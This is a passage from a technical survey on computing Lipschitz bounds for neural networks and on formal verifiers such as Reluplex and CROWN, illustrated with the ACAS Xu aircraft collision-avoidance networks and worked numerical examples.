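Several researchers have applied the grid method, or the idea behind it, to other networks. Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski (2002), in *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications*, extended the use of Lipschitz constants to networks with several layers whose neurons compute polynomials. These networks were meant to replace lookup tables in flight control. Polynomials of degree two or higher get steeper without limit as their inputs grow, so these networks have no useful global Lipschitz constant, and the analysis must be restricted to a bounded box of inputs. When the paper appeared, the US Federal Aviation Administration was qualifying a software tool based on the method.

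*Guaranteed approximation error estimation of neural networks and model modification* (2022) used Lipschitz constants for a similar purpose, with set calculations as an alternative. One application was network compression, in which a small network has to stay close to a large one, much as Zakrzewski's network had to stay close to a lookup table.

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2024), in *Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks*, changed the network's design instead of the way its Lipschitz constant is calculated. They wanted to learn a system's law of motion, the function that gives its rate of change in each state, from recorded trajectories. Training can leave an ordinary network with any Lipschitz constant. They built theirs from layers that cannot increase the distance between two inputs, whatever weights training produces, so they could fix an upper bound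 γ on the whole network's Lipschitz constant in advance.

To bound the network's error, they divide the state space into cells, as Zakrzewski did. The true function is unknown, so they cannot evaluate it at the corners and instead use the recorded points in or near each cell. For each point, they add the mismatch between network and data to (K + γ) times the distance from the point to the farthest corner, where K is a Lipschitz constant for the true function. They keep the smallest result in each cell, where Zakrzewski would average, and then take the largest of these over all cells.

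On a simulated linear system with two state variables, the constrained network and an ordinary one fitted the test data equally well, with mean squared errors of 0.00540 and 0.00541. With cells 0.05 wide, however, the guaranteed error limit was 0.51 for the constrained network and 2.36 for the ordinary one. Most of the difference comes from their Lipschitz bounds, which were 2.01 and 18.9. On a simulated robot arm, the limits were 0.83 and 4.11. Doubling the cell width raised the constrained network's limit on the linear system only from 0.51 to 0.64, because cell size does not affect the mismatch at the recorded points or the gaps between them.

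Zakrzewski could calculate every constant from the network's weights and the simulation's tables, but Wei and colleagues have to estimate K from the slopes between recorded points and assume that the points are close enough together. They also treat the recorded rates of change as exact, although these come from noisy, filtered measurements. Their theorem allows for errors in the data, but the algorithm that produced these figures does not. If the true function is steeper somewhere than the estimated K, the real error can exceed the calculated limit.

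## How closely a network's Lipschitz constant can be computed

Zakrzewski's formulas for K_f apply to a network with one hidden layer. For a deeper network, the product of the layers' norms is still a valid upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, but it tends to become looser with every layer. Scaman and Virmaux measured this on ReLU networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, which they trained on a synthetic function. With only two inputs, they could estimate the true constant well by computing the gradient on a grid and taking its greatest length. The table also includes SeqLip, their own method:

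| Layers | Product of Frobenius norms | Product of spectral norms | SeqLip | Steepest gradient on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 648 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 |
| 5 | 4,283 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 |
| 7 | 22,341 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 |
| 10 | 7,343,800 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

Noise of size 0.01 can move the ten-layer network's output by about 0.17, according to the grid, while the product of spectral norms gives an upper bound of 192.

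One reason for the gap is that the worst directions of successive layers rarely line up. Scaman and Virmaux calculated the resulting overestimate for an ideal case, in which each matrix stretches one random direction far more than all others. The activations can damp some entries of a change and so turn it towards the next matrix's worst direction, but in a wide layer this recovers only 1/π of the full stretch. Each activation layer therefore makes the product about three times too large. With four activation layers between five matrices, the product is too large by a factor of π⁴, or about 97.

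For each activation layer, SeqLip searches for the pattern of slopes that passes on the greatest change from one matrix to the next. If a layer has up to about 20 neurons, it can try every on/off pattern. For wider layers it improves a pattern step by step and may miss the one that passes on the most change, so Fazlyab and colleagues warn that the result can fall below the true constant. Scaman and Virmaux found an error of at most 1% in the cases they could check.

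The other reason is that the neurons are not all active at once. The network ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) returns t, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its two weight matrices each have norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2. The slope would be 2 if both neurons were active together, but one is active only for positive t and the other only for negative t.

### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

An exact method has to find the worst pattern of active neurons, and Scaman and Virmaux's proof of NP-hardness shows that no shortcut exists in general. Take a network with one hidden layer of n ReLUs and a single output, with all output weights equal to 1. Let σ be a list with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one, and let h_i be the list of weights from input i to the neurons. The slope of the output with respect to input i is the sum of the weights leading to active neurons, h_iᵀσ.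 If the rows of the first weight matrix are linearly independent, every pattern σ occurs for some input, and therefore

K² = max over σ of (h₁ᵀσ)² + (h₂ᵀσ)² + …

The patterns are the corners of an n-dimensional cube. Finding the corner that maximizes a function of this kind is NP-hard, and a fast method for computing K exactly would also solve that problem quickly. A layer of 30 neurons has about a billion patterns, and a layer of 300 has about 10⁹⁰.

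The proof concerns computing the constant exactly for worst-case networks. It does not rule out upper bounds that are much tighter than the product of norms and still quick to compute.

### LipSDP: from slopes to a matrix inequality

Fazlyab and colleagues' method, LipSDP, bounds all the layers jointly. Consider two inputs that differ by d. The input to neuron k then changes by some amount p_k, and its output by q_k. If the slope of the activation always lies between 0 and 1, as it does for the ReLU, the hyperbolic tangent and the sigmoid, then q_k lies between 0 and p_k. A single quadratic inequality expresses this:

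q_k (p_k − q_k) ≥ 0.

The next step is to multiply each neuron's inequality by 2λ_k, where λ_k is any number that is not negative, and add them all up. The sum cannot be negative either. For one hidden layer, the output changes by W₂q. Suppose that some choice of multipliers and some number ρ satisfy

‖W₂q‖² − ρ‖d‖² + 2 Σ λ_k q_k (p_k − q_k) ≤ 0

for every d and every q. In the actual network the sum is at least zero, so ‖W₂q‖² can be at most ρ‖d‖², and K = √ρ is a Lipschitz constant.

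Since p = W₁d, the left side is a quadratic function of the entries of d and q. It is never positive exactly when the symmetric matrix

M = [ −ρI , W₁ᵀT ; TW₁ , W₂ᵀW₂ − 2T ]

is negative semidefinite, meaning that it has no positive eigenvalue. (The semicolon separates the two rows of blocks, I is the identity matrix and T is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers.) The entries of M depend linearly on ρ and the multipliers. Finding the smallest ρ for which the condition holds is therefore a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization problem that standard software can solve to its global minimum. A deeper network has one such inequality per neuron and a larger matrix that covers all the layers.

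In the small network from the previous section, one neuron has incoming weights (0.1, 0) and outgoing weight 1, and the other has incoming weights (0, 1) and outgoing weight 0.1. The spectral formula gave K = 1.005, and the neuron-by-neuron formula gave K = 0.2. With multipliers λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 0.02, the matrix condition holds for ρ = 0.02, which gives K = 0.141. This is the smallest possible constant, because the gradient is (0.1, 0.1), of length 0.141, wherever both slopes equal 1. The spectral result was too large because it combined one neuron's large incoming weight with the other's large outgoing weight. The unequal multipliers prevent this by compensating for the difference in incoming weights.

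Anyone can check the result by inserting the multipliers into M and computing its eigenvalues, without trusting the optimization software. This matters because solvers work with rounded numbers and sometimes stop too early.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) points out, so √ρ is generally larger than the true constant. The inequalities let each q_k lie anywhere between 0 and p_k, regardless of the other neurons. For ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t), LipSDP therefore gives 2, the same as the product of norms. It could not give less, because M does not contain the biases and so must also cover ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(1 − t), whose slope is 2 between −1 and 1.

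### Variants, cost and comparison with the product

LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier per neuron, as above. LipSDP-Layer has one per layer, which makes it faster but gives a looser bound. For a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, Fazlyab and colleagues needed 5 seconds with LipSDP-Neuron and 3 with LipSDP-Layer; for 3,000 neurons, they needed 735 and 473 seconds. For deep networks, they computed a constant for each group of five layers and multiplied the constants together. With this approach, LipSDP-Neuron took about 12 minutes on a network with 500 layers of 100 neurons.

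Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, ran both variants on random ReLU networks with five inputs and two outputs. With 40 neurons per layer and no splitting, the results were:

| Layers | Product of spectral norms | LipSDP-Layer | LipSDP-Neuron | Time for LipSDP-Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.3 | 5.54 | 3.77 | 7 s |
| 10 | 81.7 | 3.80 | 1.95 | 7 s |
| 15 | 1,209 | 10.1 | 3.91 | 21 s |
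| 20 | 5,187 | 10.9 | 3.19 | 51 s |
| 25 | 24,404 | 9.57 | 2.11 | 98 s |

At five layers the product is 6 times the LipSDP-Neuron bound, and at 25 layers it is more than 11,000 times the bound. Xu and Sivaranjani describe LipSDP's computation time as exponential in the number of layers, but these times grow more slowly. Going from 10 to 20 layers multiplies the time by about seven, close to the factor of eight that cubic growth would give.

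Fazlyab and colleagues also tested classifiers of handwritten digits with five hidden layers. LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than SeqLip and another earlier method, and they concluded that its bounds almost coincided with the true constants. They based this on the norm of the product of the weight matrices, which they treated as a lower bound on the true constant. This norm is the greatest stretch when every activation has slope 1 at once, which may never happen in a ReLU network. For example, the norm is 2 for ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t), but the true constant is 1. LipSDP's bound can never be below the norm, because its inequalities always allow q_k = p_k. When the two agree, the bound is the smallest LipSDP can give, but the true constant of a ReLU network may still be smaller.

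### An error in the most accurate variant

The original paper had a third variant, LipSDP-Network, with an extra multiplier for every pair of neurons. Its justification was that all neurons share the same activation function, so the changes in two neurons should obey the slope limits relative to each other:

(q₁ − q₂) ((p₁ − p₂) − (q₁ − q₂)) ≥ 0.

Pauli, Koch and colleagues showed in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) that this inequality is false. If the input of one ReLU rises from −1.5 to 0 and that of another rises from 0 to 1, then p₁ = 1.5, q₁ = 0 and p₂ = q₂ = 1, so the left side is −1 × 1.5 = −1.5. Both neurons have the same activation function, but the first is on its flat part and the second is on its steep part.

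The error can make a bound worthless. Pauli and colleagues give the example of the network

f(t) = tanh(t + 1) − tanh(t − 1) − 0.5,

which closely follows the cosine between −π/2 and π/2. At t = −1 its slope is 0.93. Both hidden neurons respond equally to a change in t, so p₁ = p₂, and the false inequality reduces to −(q₁ − q₂)² ≥ 0. This forces q₁ = q₂, and the output, which depends on the difference between the two neurons, appears never to change. LipSDP-Network would accept any K above zero, however small. An engineer who relied on it would conclude that noise has practically no effect.

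Pauli and colleagues restated the theorem for a diagonal T, which leaves out the pair multipliers. LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer remain valid. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses a diagonal T for this reason. The 2026 review by Luo and colleagues still takes its set of multipliers from the disproved lemma, so anyone implementing the method from a secondary source should check that T is diagonal.

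*A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024) derives valid inequalities that couple multiple ReLUs. These lowered the bound on a small network's Lipschitz constant from 1.2528 to 1.1817, or by about 6%. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) gives inequalities for activations such as GroupSort, to which LipSDP's original inequalities do not apply.

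### Local constants and the Jacobian over a box

As with Zakrzewski's network, restricting the inputs to a small region can lower the constant. In a ReLU network, this is because many neurons may stay active or stay inactive throughout the region. A calculation of the local Lipschitz constant can take these neurons into account, along with the biases that help determine which neurons they are.

One way to find a local constant is to bound the network's Jacobian, the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input. With a single output, the Jacobian is just the gradient. The calculation starts from the input box and works out a range for the input of each neuron, layer by layer. From that range follows a range of slopes for the activation. A ReLU whose input stays positive has slope 1, one whose input stays negative has slope 0, and one whose input can change sign has a slope between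 0 and 1. Multiplying these slope ranges by the weight matrices then gives lower and upper limits for each entry of the Jacobian. If J_i is the largest absolute slope with respect to sensor i anywhere in the box, and that sensor can err by at most b_i, the noise can move the output by at most

J₁b₁ + J₂b₂ + … + J_m b_m.

This works because the straight line between two points of a box stays inside the box, so the slope limits hold along the whole line. Sensors with different noise bounds need no rescaling, and the formula does not enclose the noise in a ball.

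For the two-sensor network of the first section, let both readings lie between 0.9 and 1.1. Their sum is then always positive, so the first ReLU has slope 1. Their difference can have either sign, so the other ReLU has some slope s between 0 and 1. The gradient is

(0.5 − 0.5s, 0.5 + 0.5s),

and its entries are at most 0.5 and 1. The noise can therefore move the output by at most 0.5 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.15. The product of layer norms in the max-norm gave 0.20, and the exact answer is 0.10. The remaining looseness arises because the two limits require different values of s. The entries add up to 1 whatever s is, and a method that keeps s in the formula finds the exact answer.

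*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) distinguishes this kind of calculation from exact methods, which take exponential time. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) describes one exact method, Jordan and Dimakis's LipMIP, as a mixed-integer program that finds the exact local constant of a ReLU network. A mixed-integer program is an optimization problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The search is easier over a small region, because only neurons that can switch on or off within the region add patterns to try. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023) computes upper bounds on local constants with semidefinite programs and gives a test that can confirm a bound is exact.

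### Faster estimators for deep networks

Most work since LipSDP has tried to avoid its single large matrix. In 2024 Xu and Sivaranjani showed that the large matrix inequality is equivalent to a chain of small ones, one per layer. Their method, ECLipsE, uses this chain, so its computing time grows in proportion to the number of layers. Its bound is somewhat looser than LipSDP's because it fixes each layer's multipliers after looking only one layer ahead. A variant, ECLipsE-Fast, uses one multiplier per layer and calculates it from a formula rather than by optimization.

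ECLipsE-Gen-Local adds information about the input region. Before each layer, it multiplies the local constant found so far for each neuron's input by the radius of the region, which gives the range of that input. The range gives limits α and β on the activation's slope, and the inequality (q − αp)(βp − q) ≥ 0 replaces the one for slopes between 0 and 1. Tighter slope limits can only lower LipSDP's optimal bound. (For the hyperbolic tangent, the formula printed for β is too low when the range includes zero, where the slope is 1. A program that follows it would not be sound.)

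Xu and Sivaranjani compared these methods on a laptop. For their random ReLU network with 25 layers of 60 neurons, they obtained these bounds:

| Method | Inputs covered | Bound on K | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | all | 106,596 | – |
| ECLipsE-Fast | all | 270 | 0.05 s |
| ECLipsE | all | 34.2 | 44 s |
| LipSDP-Layer | all | 30.6 | 186 s |
| LipSDP-Neuron | all | 7.95 | 417 s |
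| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, closed formula | within 1 of a given point | 206 | 0.3 s |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, most accurate | within 1 of a given point | 0.002 | 36 s |

On Xu and Sivaranjani's 20 small networks, ECLipsE's bound was 1.2 to 9 times as large as LipSDP-Neuron's. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes ECLipsE's bounds as nearly as tight as LipSDP's, which is fair only when both are compared with the product of norms. The paper also describes EP-LipSDP, which turns LipSDP into an optimization over eigenvalues and keeps its optimal bound.

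The largest networks in the comparison had 70 layers. With 60 neurons per layer, the product of norms was 7 × 10¹³. GLipSDP, which matched LipSDP-Neuron's bounds on all the small networks, gave 201 in just over nine minutes. LipSDP-Neuron, split into groups of ten layers, gave 1,760 in three minutes. Multiplying the groups' constants brings back the assumption that worst directions line up, which here makes the bound almost nine times as large as GLipSDP's. With 120 neurons per layer, split LipSDP-Neuron certified a constant of 32,328 in 27 minutes, but with that constant, noise of size 0.001 would still give an output interval of ±32.

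The size of the region can matter more than the choice of method. On random networks with 128 neurons per layer and leaky ReLUs, which have a small positive slope for negative inputs instead of zero, the most accurate variant of ECLipsE-Gen-Local gave these bounds:

| Radius of the region | 5 layers | 30 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 1,804,000 |
| 1 | 9.18 | 938,200 |
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 84,710 |
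| 0.04 | 0.946 | 0.0090 |
| 0.008 | 0.304 | 0.0021 |
| 0.0016 | 0.235 | 0.0022 |
| 0.00032 | 0.235 | 0.0015 |
| Gradient length at the centre | 0.235 | 0.0015 |

For the 30-layer network, the bound falls by a factor of more than nine million when the radius shrinks from 0.2 to 0.04. When no neuron in a layer can cross its kink, the layer is linear throughout the region, and the method multiplies its matrix with the next layer's before taking any norm. The ranges in later layers then become narrower, which makes more layers linear. If the sensors' noise bounds put the radius just above the value at which a layer becomes linear, a slightly better sensor could turn a useless guarantee into a tight one. The method works with balls, so m sensors that each have noise bound b require a radius of b√m.

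These networks have random weights, and a gradient of 0.0015 means that the 30-layer network hardly responds to its input. Gains on trained networks of moderate depth are smaller. Xu and Sivaranjani used Lipschitz constants to certify how far an image can change without changing the answer of a digit classifier with three hidden layers, trained to have small slopes. On average, the distance certified with local constants was 6.14 times the distance certified with the product of norms. In *LipSSM*, Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues (2026) instead fix the constant in the network's design, as Wei and colleagues did, but for networks that process sequences.

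The bound for the 30-layer network rises slightly when the radius shrinks from 0.008 to 0.0016, although the true local constant cannot grow as the region shrinks. For one network with 15 layers of 10 neurons, the local bound was 35.0, larger than LipSDP-Neuron's global bound of 8.26. Both effects come from choosing the multipliers layer by layer. The remedy, as with Zakrzewski's three formulas, is to compute several bounds and keep the smallest.

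### Estimates from sampled gradients

One can estimate K with much less computation by taking the greatest gradient length found across many inputs. CLEVER, a method that Weng, Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, does this at random points near a given input. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to extrapolate from the longest gradients in the sample to the local constant. Fazlyab and colleagues note that the method works on large networks but does not guarantee an upper bound. The greatest length in a sample is only a lower bound on K, and the extrapolated value may be too low or too high.

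Sampling can miss the steepest slope even when a network has only two inputs. For Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer network, the largest gradient had length 17.1 on a grid of inputs but only 10.0 at the data points. Simulated annealing, a random search that gradually concentrates on promising regions, found only 5.77. An output interval calculated with K = 5.77 would be about a third as wide as one calculated with K = 17.1, and noise within the allowed range could push the output outside it.

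Sampled gradients are still useful for measuring how loose a certified bound can be. For the five-layer network at radius 0.04, the gradient at the centre shows that the local constant is at least 0.235, and ECLipsE-Gen-Local certifies that it is at most 0.946, so the certified bound is at most about four times too large. For Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer image classifier, the largest sampled value was 108 and SeqLip's estimate was 820,000, so the true constant could be almost anywhere between them.

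## Collision-avoidance networks: general methods for verifying a network over an input box

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about a network's output at every point in a box of possible sensor readings, whereas a Lipschitz constant reduces the network's response to noise to a single number. Researchers developed many of today's verifiers using the same test case, 45 small networks that produce collision-avoidance advice for aircraft.

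The networks are a prototype for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) explains that the system originally took its advice from a lookup table of more than 2 GB, a lot of memory for certified avionics. The networks that replace the table need less than 3 MB.

Seven variables describe an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder: its distance, bearing and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The developers restricted the time to nine values and the previous advice to five, and trained one network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five variables as inputs, has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total, and scores five manoeuvres, with the lowest score marking the best. The manoeuvres are "clear of conflict" (the aircraft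 can keep its course) and a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or strong turn (3 degrees per second) to the left or right.

Sensor noise raises the same problem for a collision-avoidance network as for a fuel gauge, although the network outputs scores rather than an estimate of a hidden quantity. The measured distance, angles and speeds, together with their noise bounds, define an input box. If the network advises a strong left turn at the measured values, noise cannot change that advice as long as the other four scores stay above the score for "strong left" everywhere in the box. A verifier therefore has to prove that four differences between outputs are positive. For an estimator, the verifier has to decide whether the output can exceed some number c. Repeating this check with different values of c locates the upper end of the output interval by halving the range of candidates each time.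 Ten checks narrow that range to about a thousandth of its initial width.

### Reluplex

Before Katz and colleagues published their verifier, Reluplex, dedicated tools could handle only networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm that searches for numbers satisfying a set of linear equations and limits. A network's weighted sums are linear equations and an input box is a set of limits, so the simplex method can handle everything except the ReLUs. Reluplex gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output. It temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function and corrects these violations one at a time.

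Suppose we want to know whether ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t) can reach 0.5 for some t between 0 and 1. All variables start at 0. Reluplex raises the output to 0.5, which forces the output of the first ReLU to 0.5 although its input is still 0. It then raises this input to 0.5, which forces t to 0.5 and gives the second ReLU an input of −0.5 and an output of 0. Every equation and limit now holds, so the output can reach 0.5, at t = 0.5.

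If five repairs have not settled a ReLU, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with that ReLU active and one with it inactive. Splitting on all 300 ReLUs would produce far too many cases, but in the experiments, splitting on about a tenth of them often narrowed the limits enough to fix the state of all the others.

To prove a property, Reluplex searches for an input that violates it, and the property holds if no such input exists. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks:

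| Property | Networks | Outcome | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear" at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 |
| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder close ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 |
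| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

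The violations of property 2 were acceptable, because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. The violation of property 8 was a fault. The network's output differed from the lookup table's, as simulations had already suggested, and the remedy was to retrain the network. Property 7 covers the full range of both angles and very wide ranges of distance and speed, and Reluplex could not determine whether it holds.

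Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to a measured situation could change the advice. For five arbitrary situations, they let every input vary by up to δ in either direction. Here are the results for three of them:

| δ | Situation 1 | Situation 3 | Situation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | proved, 57 s | proved, 1 s | proved, 6 s |
| 0.025 | proved, 609 s | proved, 53 s | proved, 221 s |
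| 0.05 | violated, 24 s | proved, 99 s | proved, 1,331 s |
| 0.075 | violated, 239 s | proved, 436 s | proved, 4,344 s |
| 0.1 | violated, 135 s | proved, 863 s | proved, 14,560 s |

In situation 1, noise of up to 0.025 in each input cannot change the advice, but some combination of errors up to 0.05 can. In situation 5, making the box ten times as wide increased the solving time from six seconds to four hours. The experiment used the same δ for all five inputs, but a box with a different noise bound for each sensor is no harder to check.

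Verifiers have since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest in which three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances, each consisting of one property of one network, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours for each network on which it proved property 1. PyRAT, a verifier from the Université Paris-Saclay and the research institute CEA-List, took less than three seconds for each of the 45 networks, including the four on which Reluplex had timed out. Some of this gain comes from faster hardware.

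### Why verification is NP-complete

Finding an input that violates a property is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed violation checks it quickly, but finding one is NP-hard, as is computing an exact Lipschitz constant. Katz and colleagues prove the hardness by turning 3-SAT, a logic problem with no known fast solution method, into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause is true.

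Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not x" becomes 1 − x. For a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃,

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

is 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if all are 0. A network that adds up y over n clauses can reach n exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

The proof by Katz and colleagues requires each input to be exactly 0 or 1, but an input box also allows every value in between. The condition they add to exclude intermediate values does not work as printed, because every input from 0 to 1 satisfies it. The proof is easy to repair by requiring ReLU(0.5 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.5) to equal 0.5. This sum is the distance of x from 0.5, which within the box equals 0.5 only when x is 0 or 1.

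As with the Lipschitz constant, the proof concerns only the hardest cases. Even when networks are built from such puzzles, size alone does not make a problem unsolvable in practice. VNN-COMP 2026 included 100 of these problems, with 2 to 100 variables, and four verifiers settled every one.

### Interval arithmetic

Current verifiers combine several ways of bounding a network. The two-sensor network from the first section is small enough to work through each one in full. Its output is f(z) = 0.5·ReLU(z₁ + z₂) − 0.5·ReLU(z₁ − z₂), where the readings z₁ and z₂ both lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The exact output interval is [0.90, 1.10].

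Interval arithmetic is the loosest method and the cheapest. It replaces every number in the calculation by a lower and an upper limit. In a weighted sum, a positive weight takes the lower limit of its input to calculate the lower limit of the sum, and a negative weight takes the upper limit. A ReLU acts on both limits separately. For the two-sensor network,

z₁ + z₂ lies in [1.8, 2.2], and so does its ReLU;
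z₁ − z₂ lies in [−0.2, 0.2], so its ReLU lies in [0, 0.2].

The lower bound on the output is then 0.5 × 1.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.80, and the upper bound is 0.5 × 2.2 − 0 = 1.10. The upper bound is exact. The lower bound is too low because a sum of 1.8 requires both readings to be 0.9, while a difference of 0.2 requires the first reading to be 1.1. Each limit is correct for its own neuron, but the neurons share their inputs and cannot reach these limits together.

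This loss can grow quickly with depth. For example, a layer might replace two numbers by their sum and difference, each divided by √2, and use biases that keep every ReLU active. Two such layers in a row return the original numbers, apart from the biases. But interval arithmetic makes the intervals √2 times wider at each layer, so after 20 layers they are 1,024 times too wide.

Splitting the input box into smaller boxes tightens the bounds on the output. Cutting the range of each reading at 1.0 divides the box into four, and interval arithmetic on the four boxes gives a combined output interval of [0.85, 1.10]. Halving every range produces only 32 boxes for a network with five inputs, but about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of a small image, which is too many to check.

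### Linear relaxation

A relaxation replaces a nonlinear function with simpler bounds that enclose it. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, a relaxation that encloses each neuron's activation function between two straight lines. The bounds on the output are then linear functions of the sensor readings, and they retain the dependence between neurons that share inputs.

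A ReLU whose input t is always positive or always negative is already linear. If t can lie anywhere between l < 0 and u > 0, the neuron is undecided, and three inequalities hold:

ReLU(t) ≥ 0, ReLU(t) ≥ t, ReLU(t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l).

They enclose the bent graph of the ReLU in a triangle. In the two-sensor network, z₁ + z₂ is always positive, and only the neuron with input t = z₁ − z₂ is undecided. With l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, the upper line is 0.5t + 0.1. The network subtracts this neuron, so its upper line gives a lower bound on the output:

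f(z) ≥ 0.5(z₁ + z₂) − 0.5(0.5(z₁ − z₂) + 0.1) = 0.25z₁ + 0.75z₂ − 0.05.

Both coefficients are positive, so the right side is lowest when both readings are 0.9, where it equals 0.85. For the upper bound, ReLU(t) ≥ 0 gives f(z) ≤ 0.5(z₁ + z₂) ≤ 1.10. The output interval is therefore [0.85, 1.10]. Interval arithmetic needed four boxes to reach the same result.

In a deeper network, CROWN works backward from the output, replacing each layer's activation functions with lines until only the inputs remain. The sign of each coefficient determines whether the upper or the lower line applies. The method needs l and u for every neuron, so it first computes them with the same calculation, one hidden layer at a time. It also handles the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent and the arctangent by drawing lines above and below each curve.

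### Choosing the best lines

CROWN uses one lower line per neuron, and any line αt with α between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU. Its predecessor, Fast-Lin, gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one. CROWN chooses each neuron's slope according to its range, which gives tighter bounds. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing them in the direction that tightens the final bound. Any slopes in the allowed range give a sound bound, so the search can be stopped early, though the bound may be looser.

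The slope makes no difference to the two-sensor interval above, but it does matter for the amount by which the output can exceed the first reading. Replacing the undecided ReLU by αt gives

f(z) − z₁ ≤ 0.5(1 + α)(z₂ − z₁) ≤ 0.1(1 + α).

This limit is 0.20 with α = 1 and 0.10 with α = 0. The value of 0.10 is exact because readings of 0.9 and 1.1 give an output of 1.0.

### Splitting on the undecided neuron

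Splitting the undecided ReLU into two cases can raise the lower end of the two-sensor interval above 0.85, which no slope can do. If z₁ − z₂ ≤ 0, the ReLU is inactive and the output is 0.5(z₁ + z₂). If z₁ − z₂ ≥ 0, it is active and the output is z₂. Both expressions lie between 0.90 and 1.10, and one case must apply, so the output interval is [0.90, 1.10], which is exact.

Here the linear formula alone was enough in both cases. In general, a verifier must also use the condition that defines the case. When z₁ − z₂ ≥ 0, for example, the output is z₂ and cannot exceed z₁. Over the whole input box, however, z₂ − z₁ can be as large as 0.20, and a program that ignores the condition would report that limit. Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, add the condition to the bound with a multiplier β, which can be any number that is not negative. In this case,

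z₂ − z₁ ≤ z₂ − z₁ + β(z₁ − z₂),

and β = 1 makes the right side 0, the correct limit. Like α, β affects only the tightness of the bound, and gradient steps can adjust both together.

### Branch and bound on a graphics processor

If a network has many undecided neurons, splitting on all of them produces too many cases, so branch and bound splits only where necessary. The program first computes a bound for the whole input box. If this bound does not prove the property, the program splits on one neuron and computes a bound for each half. It discards every half in which the property is proved and splits the others again. A separate search follows the network's gradient to look for a violation and stops the calculation if it finds one. For ReLU networks, branch and bound is complete because eventually no undecided neurons remain. Stopping early still gives a sound output interval, whose ends are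 the worst bounds among the remaining cases.

Older verifiers solved a separate linear program for each case. α,β-CROWN, a verifier from the University of Illinois and other universities, bounds each case by multiplying matrices, with α and β adjusted as described above. Every case requires the same operations, so a graphics processor (GPU) can bound a large batch at once. Wang and colleagues found this up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programs. α,β-CROWN also adds inequalities that rule out certain combinations of neuron states, and uses a general optimization solver for some smaller networks.

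For networks with few inputs, a program can split the input box instead of the neurons. In VNN-COMP 2026, the entry SuperSimple used CROWN and α-CROWN without any splitting and proved only 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu instances in which the property holds. Another entry, Agate, proved 85 with plain interval arithmetic by splitting the input box. On malware classifiers with about 4,000 inputs, however, SuperSimple proved 120 instances and Agate proved none.

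### Why relaxations loosen

The triangle around an undecided ReLU extends furthest above the true graph at t = 0, where the gap is −lu/(u − l). If the input ranges from −r to r, this gap is r/2. Doubling the noise bounds in the two-sensor network therefore doubles the gap from 0.1 to 0.2, and the lower end of the relaxed interval is then 0.10 below the exact value instead of 0.05. In a larger network, a wider box also makes more neurons undecided, and each adds another triangle.

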